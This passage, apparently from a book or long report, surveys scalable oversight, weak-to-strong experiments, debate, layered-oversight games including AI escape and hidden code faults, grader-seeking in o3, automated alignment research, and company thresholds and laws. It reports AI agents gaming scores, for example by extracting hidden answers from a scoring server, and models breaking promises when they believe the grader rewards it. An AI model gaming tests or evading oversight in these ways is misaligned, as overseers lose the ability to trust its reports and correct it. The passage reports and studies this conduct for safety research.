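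That decision can be difficult even with good measurements. In the study by Kattamuri and colleagues, the set that started with a moderate level of bias became less biased on one measure and more biased on the other. The people whose ratings trained reward models to give African American Language lower scores may have thought they were judging quality. Many views once considered common sense are now considered prejudice, and today's developers cannot know which of their own views will later be considered prejudice too. They can at least keep the original human text and the early models, so that their successors can go back and choose differently.

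## Experiments on overseeing an AI smarter than its overseer

Developers who want a successor model to be as honest as its predecessor must be able to tell when it is being honest. They can usually check a model's answer by working it out themselves or asking an expert, but not when nobody can do the work or even follow it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its supervisors would not be able to tell reliably whether the code was safe to run or whether the assistant answered questions about it honestly. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a system scalable oversight.

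Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. Someone who can't factor a huge number can still multiply the proposed factors to see if they are right. But most questions about whether an AI system is behaving well have no such easy check. Researchers also have no vastly superhuman system to test, so most experiments use a weak model in place of human overseers and a stronger model in place of the future system.

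### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried training a strong model on a weak model's answers, mistakes included. Their method had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. Its score is the floor.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's answers to new questions.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

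The measure of success is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the large model recovers despite its weak teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would score 60 and recover none of it.

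With a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training, so the teacher only has to bring this out. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident, which made it easier for it to depart from the teacher's answers, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. But results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real safety training.

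Superhuman systems may be harder to supervise than GPT-4 was in these tests. They will have learned a great deal about how people think, so they could easily learn to reproduce their supervisors' errors, whereas GPT-4 had probably learned little about the errors of a tiny model. GPT-4's training data also included many human-level answers, but nobody has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. The measure is also limited, because researchers need correct answers to find the ceiling and so can calculate the recovered share only on problems where they don't need a weak teacher.

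### Anthropic's April 2026 experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving this research problem to Claude. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a four-billion-parameter model with a half-billion-parameter teacher. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in five more days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

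The 97 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions. Results on new kinds of data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, about twice what the human-tuned methods recovered there. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse.

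The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78 per cent of the gap, while another had recovered 97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method too crudely. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data that may be absent elsewhere.

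The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up or down. Limiting submissions prevented this only if the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

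People chose the problem, the models, the data and the measure of success. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times the 23 per cent that the researchers had recovered. The agents designed all their own experiments, and the researchers could still understand the resulting methods. Checking a method took people far less time than inventing one would have. Wen and colleagues expect that if agents keep optimizing for scores alone, some of the winning methods will become hard for anyone to verify.

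### Debate

Another approach is to help the judge through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find an error alone will recognize it when one debater points it out. For example, a judge with no time to read a long report can still check a sentence that one debater quotes against the other.

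Debate seems to work better with people as judges than with weaker models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people correct their judgements, but gave AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results with AI judges, but covers only problems with answers that researchers can verify.

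Engels, Baek and colleagues point out that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. One side of a question may also be easier to argue, whether or not it is true. And debaters could learn to exploit a judge's biases, a practice researchers call judge hacking.

### Oversight in layers

If people cannot check an AI far more capable than they are, perhaps they can check a slightly more capable one, which can then check one slightly more capable than itself, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this might work. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then had models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent, and calculated the guards' chances against a system 400 points above them in general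 ability.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of layers for each game. Debate appears the most successful, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates are lower for wider gaps between the overseer and the AI.

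Adding layers makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the system to be checked is 800 points above the first guard, and guards have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. A single guard is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two layers, each contest is even, so both guards succeed 25 per cent of the time. Four layers raise the overall success rate to 33 per cent, but ten lower it to 23 per cent. If guards had no advantage, a single layer would be best, so layered oversight needs tasks on which checking is easier than deceiving.

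In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better guards but hardly better opponents, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the guard. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but they did not hide faults any better. The researchers had told all the attacking models to misbehave, and the games were fairly simple, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

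### Models that side with their grader

A model's behaviour in tests may not show how it will behave elsewhere, no matter who does the checking. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both lead to the same behaviour, so nobody can tell which one the model has learned by watching it.

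Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version from the training of OpenAI's o3.

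| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's effect grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the version OpenAI released may behave differently, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. But the effect grew during a training run meant only to make the model more capable, so developers could produce the same tendency unintentionally.

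In the right-hand column, the late version looks more honest than the early one. A developer who tested it with a grader known to reward honesty would see it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time, and might conclude that training had made it more trustworthy. Further safety training may not solve this, because the model might only learn more about which behaviour graders reward in which situations. The model could then behave differently where it detects no grader, or where the grader is easy to fool.

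### Comprehension audits

Oversight can also fail long before AI surpasses human experts, because there is too much for people to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. People who don't understand the research will probably miss a faked test or a misunderstood goal.

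In a study of public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but made less than half as many comments per thousand lines as before. For changes that did show AI use, the comment rate fell to 36 per cent of the 2024 level. Cleaner code might explain part of the drop, but reviewers have probably been reading less closely.

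Their remedy, proposed in October 2026, is an oral examination for the people responsible for a piece of research:

1. Independent auditors working inside the company pick an experiment or a change to its systems, and study it.
2. They question the people responsible at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer the questions.
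3. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect, including the design, how the code behaves, why the team made its decisions and what the results mean.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has shown that it understands it. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

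Auditors need to check only a sample of the company's projects. If a quarter of the projects are ones that nobody understands, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 1 per cent. If the share is 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Nobody has tried the scheme yet. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may hesitate to fail anyone, and competing companies may weaken the standard. The audits also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. A team could therefore fully understand its own work, pass the audit, and still release a model that sides with its grader. Binding audits would still restrain the loop by keeping research from running far ahead of what people can follow, and companies in a race would have good reason to resist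 that.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research but not alignment research, safety will fall behind. Many people who work on safety therefore want to automate alignment research too. Anthropic has written that it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

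The best evidence for the plan is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, including flattery, deception and social bias. The best methods reduced all ten, and the improvements held up on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also made the small models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, but never by enough to fail the researchers' check.

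Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result still supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods.

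In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that scored 158 on the Epoch index against Sonnet's 156. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is a working example of a single layer of oversight, although the two models were close in capability and the early version had already received some alignment training.

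The researchers caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and none of these produced a winning method. But Claude models did the research, approved the code and looked for the cheating. In the main experiments, they also ran and judged the final tests of behaviour. The results would therefore not include anything that all of these models tend to miss. The agents could also work only on faults for which somebody had built a test. Chen and colleagues worry that the most serious faults may appear only during days of continuous work, so that alignment improves more slowly than capability.

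Conitzer objects to going all the way. Fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher is then the last alignment work that people do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After the handover, people contribute nothing more.
2. What later systems pursue therefore depends on the system that people handed over to.
3. If that system is not already aligned, nothing afterwards brings in the human judgement that could correct it.

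The plan therefore requires people to have already solved the problem they want to hand over, at least for one very capable system. Conitzer allows for one exception, a system that could simulate people faithfully and consult them, but nobody can build that. People also learn by staying involved. Leading models have failed in several new ways in the past two years, and Conitzer is not sure anyone clearly foresaw them. If companies are going to start self-improvement regardless, Conitzer considers automated alignment a "Hail Mary" but better than nothing.

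Defenders can answer that the first automated researcher only has to be good enough to make its successor a little more trustworthy than itself, and that the successor can then do the same for its own successor. This is Good's argument applied to alignment, and it too depends on an unstated premise, which is that the errors shrink from one system to the next.

### Trust over fifty handovers

Suppose that each system aligns its successor correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that a single failure spoils every later system. After 50 handovers, the chance that the chain is still sound is

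0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60 per cent. It falls to a half after 69 handovers, which take more than 34 years at one every six months but only 16 months at one a week. Engels and colleagues call this period the control half-life, and point out that people can lengthen it by making the risky steps less frequent as well as by making each one safer.

Nobody knows how reliable a handover is. A proof that carried over from each system to the next would make it 100 per cent reliable, but no such proof exists for systems like Claude. There is also no reason to expect reliability to stay constant, and the outcome depends heavily on how it changes.

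| Assumption | Chance that the system is sound after 50 handovers |
|---|---|
| The risk is 1% at every handover, and no fault is ever repaired | 61% |
| The risk starts at 1% and halves at each handover | 98% |
| The risk starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth at each handover | 12% |
| The risk is 1%, but each handover has a 20% chance of repairing an existing fault | 95% |

In the second row, the risk halves at each step, as defenders of automated alignment hope, and the overall chance of success stays near 98 per cent however long the chain becomes. In the third row, systems gradually become harder to check. Anthropic considers both possible, and adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which is happening.

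Error correction makes a large difference even when it is unreliable, as the last row shows. But a faulty system may be bad at finding its own fault in its successor, and subliminal learning can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data. Even harmless further training can weaken a model's safety, as Pu and colleagues note in their survey. Repair therefore probably depends on checks from outside the chain, such as tests by people or comparisons with early models kept by the developer. The repair also has to happen before the faulty system does something irreversible.

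If the only danger is a flaw that the first system either has or lacks, and every successor inherits it, then either every system in the chain has the flaw or none does. With a 1 per cent chance of that flaw in the first system, the whole chain has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, whatever its length. This is Conitzer's case, in which everything depends on the first system.

But shared flaws also make extra checkers less useful. Suppose every new system starts with a serious fault, and two checkers each miss one fault in ten. If they miss faults independently, both miss the same one only once in a hundred, which gives the 99 per cent assumed above. If they have the same blind spots, the second checker adds nothing, so each handover is 90 per cent reliable and the chance of getting through 50 of them is about half of one per cent. Siding with the grader could be a shared blind spot, since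 developers train their models in similar ways. Checkers from different companies might help, but someone would first have to test whether they miss different faults.

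## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Nobody knows how reliable each handover from one AI system to the next will be. Several AI companies have promised to take extra precautions once their systems reach certain levels of ability, which they call capability thresholds. A threshold needs a quantity to measure, a level that counts as too high, and a response the company promises in advance. In Fermi's pile, detectors counted neutrons and released the safety rods if the count passed a set limit. AI companies have no such automatic mechanism, so people have to agree that the system has reached the level and then keep a promise that may have become expensive.

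### What counts as crossing the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary document that the company has revised eight times since 2023. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, a model can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

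1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
2. Progress must be twice as fast as "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.
3. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI doing research or engineering, and not to extra staff or chips.
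4. If the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the combined gain would be 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which would normally take three years. AI might therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace.

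The fourth condition is the hardest to test. A loop with a strength of 0.5 can double the pace of progress and then level off, so a doubling alone doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

In 2024, Anthropic was still committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It gave up that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must now get an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. It must delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the risk better than Anthropic has. Neither condition would be met in a close race with careless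 rivals, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

### Lines at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 have similar pairs of thresholds.

| Policy | Full automation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Twice the earlier pace |
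| OpenAI, April 2025 | An AI agent surpasses human research scientists | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Progress is substantially faster than in the past |

A company progressing at 1.9 times its old pace would arguably be over Google DeepMind's threshold, just short of Anthropic's and far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold has no number, so where it lies depends on what the company considers substantial. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the documentation for the model Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching either level before the end of 2027 at roughly 31 per cent.

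Thresholds can lead companies to pause development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). But hacking is easier to test than research speed, because a model either breaks into a system or fails to. To measure how much AI has sped up research, a company has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI.

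### The February report and its survey

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and the question then was whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would have liked. Models had already reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

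METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious faults in the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely.

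Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't contact those whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out, and asked in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

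METR also pointed out that progress could speed up enormously before full automation, for instance if AI ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests supported it and because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is available only after a release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

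### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question had changed from whether Claude could replace a junior researcher to how much it was speeding up Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

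Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

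METR published its review of this part of the report on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The threshold allowed only a yes or a no, so "not yet" accurately reported the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Suppose the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3. There would then be about a 46 per cent chance that the true factor was above two. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was probably too high, and 1.8 was a better one, the chance would still be about 25 per cent.

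The outcome of a doubtful case depends on who has to prove what. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold, which it could hardly have done with an estimate of 1.97. Under the 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so uncertainty now counts against precaution instead of in favour of it.

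Whether the threshold is crossed also depends on what the pace of progress is compared with. In the July revision, which took effect a week before the date that METR's review refers to, Anthropic clarified that AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold. If other causes were slowing progress by as much as AI was speeding it up, the overall pace would stay constant, and Anthropic saw no strong reason to expect an explosion. This refinement is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, but it also made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was getting close to it.

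By METR's central figures for October, Anthropic was still just short of the threshold. Its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, they were improving only about 1.6 times as fast as they would have without AI, and the policy requires a doubling by both comparisons. But METR's range was wide, and Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubling. A company at 1.97 with stronger models on the way might well expect one. Cotra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

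Anthropic had probably not crossed the other half of the threshold, full automation. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, although the model was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results.

Readers learned of METR's doubts 16 weeks after 15 July. In that time, at twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made about 32 weeks' worth of progress. A more useful report might have given the estimate with its range and the probability that the threshold had been crossed. The company could then have promised to act once that probability reached, say, one in four, instead of waiting until it was convinced.

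### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue.

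The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of this delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then start the training run with better ones.

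The delay does little to slow the loop, but it can still be useful. If it sets progress back by only a few days, six extra weeks of work on security and alignment could be well worth it, provided that the work gets done and needed the extra time.

Amodei also announced an experiment that could matter more if it lasts. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The six-week delay happens once, whereas this one adds two weeks to every round and so lengthens the loop's generation time. If each round still produces the same gain, the growth rate falls as follows:

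| Time per round without the wait | Time with the wait | Fall in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months and 2 weeks | 7% |
| 2 months | 2 months and 2 weeks | 19% |
| 1 month | 1 month and 2 weeks | 32% |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 50% |

The wait therefore has the most effect when the loop is fastest, which is when people most need the time. It works a little like the delayed neutrons in a reactor, but it is an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time. The previous model can also continue the research during the two weeks, so the real effect would be smaller than the table suggests. Other companies don't have to wait at all, whereas the biologists' pause of 1974 held because everyone who could do the experiments joined in.

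### Can anyone draw the line?

Anthropic writes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 the company defined acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, so in April Anthropic specified the first. Three months later it revised the definition again.

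Severin Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities about recursive self-improvement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 20 of them ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though Bodkin and colleagues count 14 in a chart from the resulting paper. The researchers disagreed about red lines, meaning thresholds that should trigger a government response. A precise red line is easier to enforce, but one researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues said "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself.

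One of the milestones the researchers suggested was top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems have since achieved without starting an intelligence explosion. When models reach a threshold and the feared result doesn't follow, a company will probably conclude that the threshold was in the wrong place, and it may be right. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint that leads only to further tests and preparations, because it no longer thought the abilities involved called for stricter safeguards. But if a company moves a threshold every time its models reach it, the threshold will not stop a dangerous model.

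The interviewees also disagreed about whether to expect an explosion. At some point, 16 of the 25 doubted that the improvements would keep producing further improvements. Some thought that AI would first need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or the ability to recognize a promising idea. But 17 raised the concern that institutions will adapt more slowly than AI advances, which could happen even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining.

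A threshold that applies only when a model is released could miss the models that matter most. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, only four expected companies to sell models capable of AI research to the public. Anthropic's policy also covers models that the company uses only internally. Once Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

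In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A threshold based on configurations may work better than one based on speed. An inspector could check whether an AI system can start a training run, or change its successor's training data, without a person's approval, and wouldn't have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety took this approach in a 2024 statement, which called for no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The weakness of this approach is that people can approve work they don't understand.

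Field's description of full automation suggests another test. In that phase, AI systems run whole research cycles and get better results without human oversight. A company could check for this by running similar projects with and without human review. If the unsupervised projects did better, the company would know it had reached the point at which competition gives it the strongest reason to remove people. But the company would have to want to find out, and a rival might use the same result to argue for removing people sooner.

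Simpler figures already exist. Anthropic has reported that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, and OpenAI publishes similar figures. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a level at which it would limit anything in response.

### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to develop or release. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

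As checks on this, at least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The argument for voluntary thresholds is that the company has the data and outsiders can hold it to a threshold it has published. METR could dispute Anthropic's "not yet" only because Anthropic had named a factor of two and then let METR see its private estimate. METR's criticisms also had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey.

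Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review but let METR publish it without redactions. It had the same power over the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and again removed nothing. The November assessment was heavily redacted, although METR could tell readers where the redactions affected its conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

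If Anthropic had formally declared the threshold crossed, an outside reviewer would have had firmer rights. Under the policy, the reviewer receives a nearly complete report and can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for work. These rights become mandatory only after Anthropic decides that its own models have crossed the threshold, so the company judges the close cases, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

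METR agreed with Anthropic in May and November that the risk was low, and there is no sign that the company concealed a serious danger. But the February report would have looked much the same if the danger had been greater, because its survey could not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent chance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some governments have begun to require transparency about advanced AI, but CSET found that their rules do not focus on how far companies have automated their research.

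## Proposals to slow or halt self-improvement by law and agreement

Anthropic judges for itself whether its models have crossed its threshold, and its rivals do not have to act on that judgment. A law could bind every company in a country, and a treaty could bind several countries. Scientists have called for controls on self-improving AI since at least 2017, but as of December 2026 neither American nor European law limited how fast a company could use its models to build better ones.

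### Two early pledges

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in January 2017 drew up 23 principles. One requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It does not specify the measures, how rapid the increase has to be, or who would check. Conitzer, who attended an AI event at Asilomar that year, recalls that the academics there were averse to speculating about the future, which may help explain why the wording is so general.

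In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on a firmer rule, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule also covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid it by giving the successor another name. The scientists also asked governments to register training runs above a certain size. The group included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

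The scientists did not define "improvement" or say whether approval had to come from a regulator or could come from any employee. Claude's work at Anthropic complies with a loose reading of the rule, because people choose the problems and supervise. On a strict reading, a company breaks the rule whenever Claude changes training code that nobody has read. The scientists could not bind their governments to either reading.

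### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that companies use internally, even before they go on sale. Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

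The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot order the company to slow down. The law defines a catastrophe by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A company whose research pace had tripled would have to report a catastrophic risk only if it expected harm on that scale.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law, but companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

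The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. Companies can show that they comply by following its code of practice, which is broader than the state laws in that it includes self-improvement and automating AI research among the abilities companies should consider when they look for serious risks. Companies also have to consider a model's whole life, including the time before release, so the code probably covers the research use of a model that the company also sells in Europe. But the Act may not cover a model that never leaves the company, which is the easiest kind to use for self-improvement.

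### The bills before Congress

The main bill in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to write risk-management frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model), undergo independent audits, report incidents, and keep assessing catastrophic risks. The largest developers would face the most requirements. The government would learn much more about self-improvement, but the bill would not limit how fast it happens.

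The bill would also replace differing state rules with a national standard. A June draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

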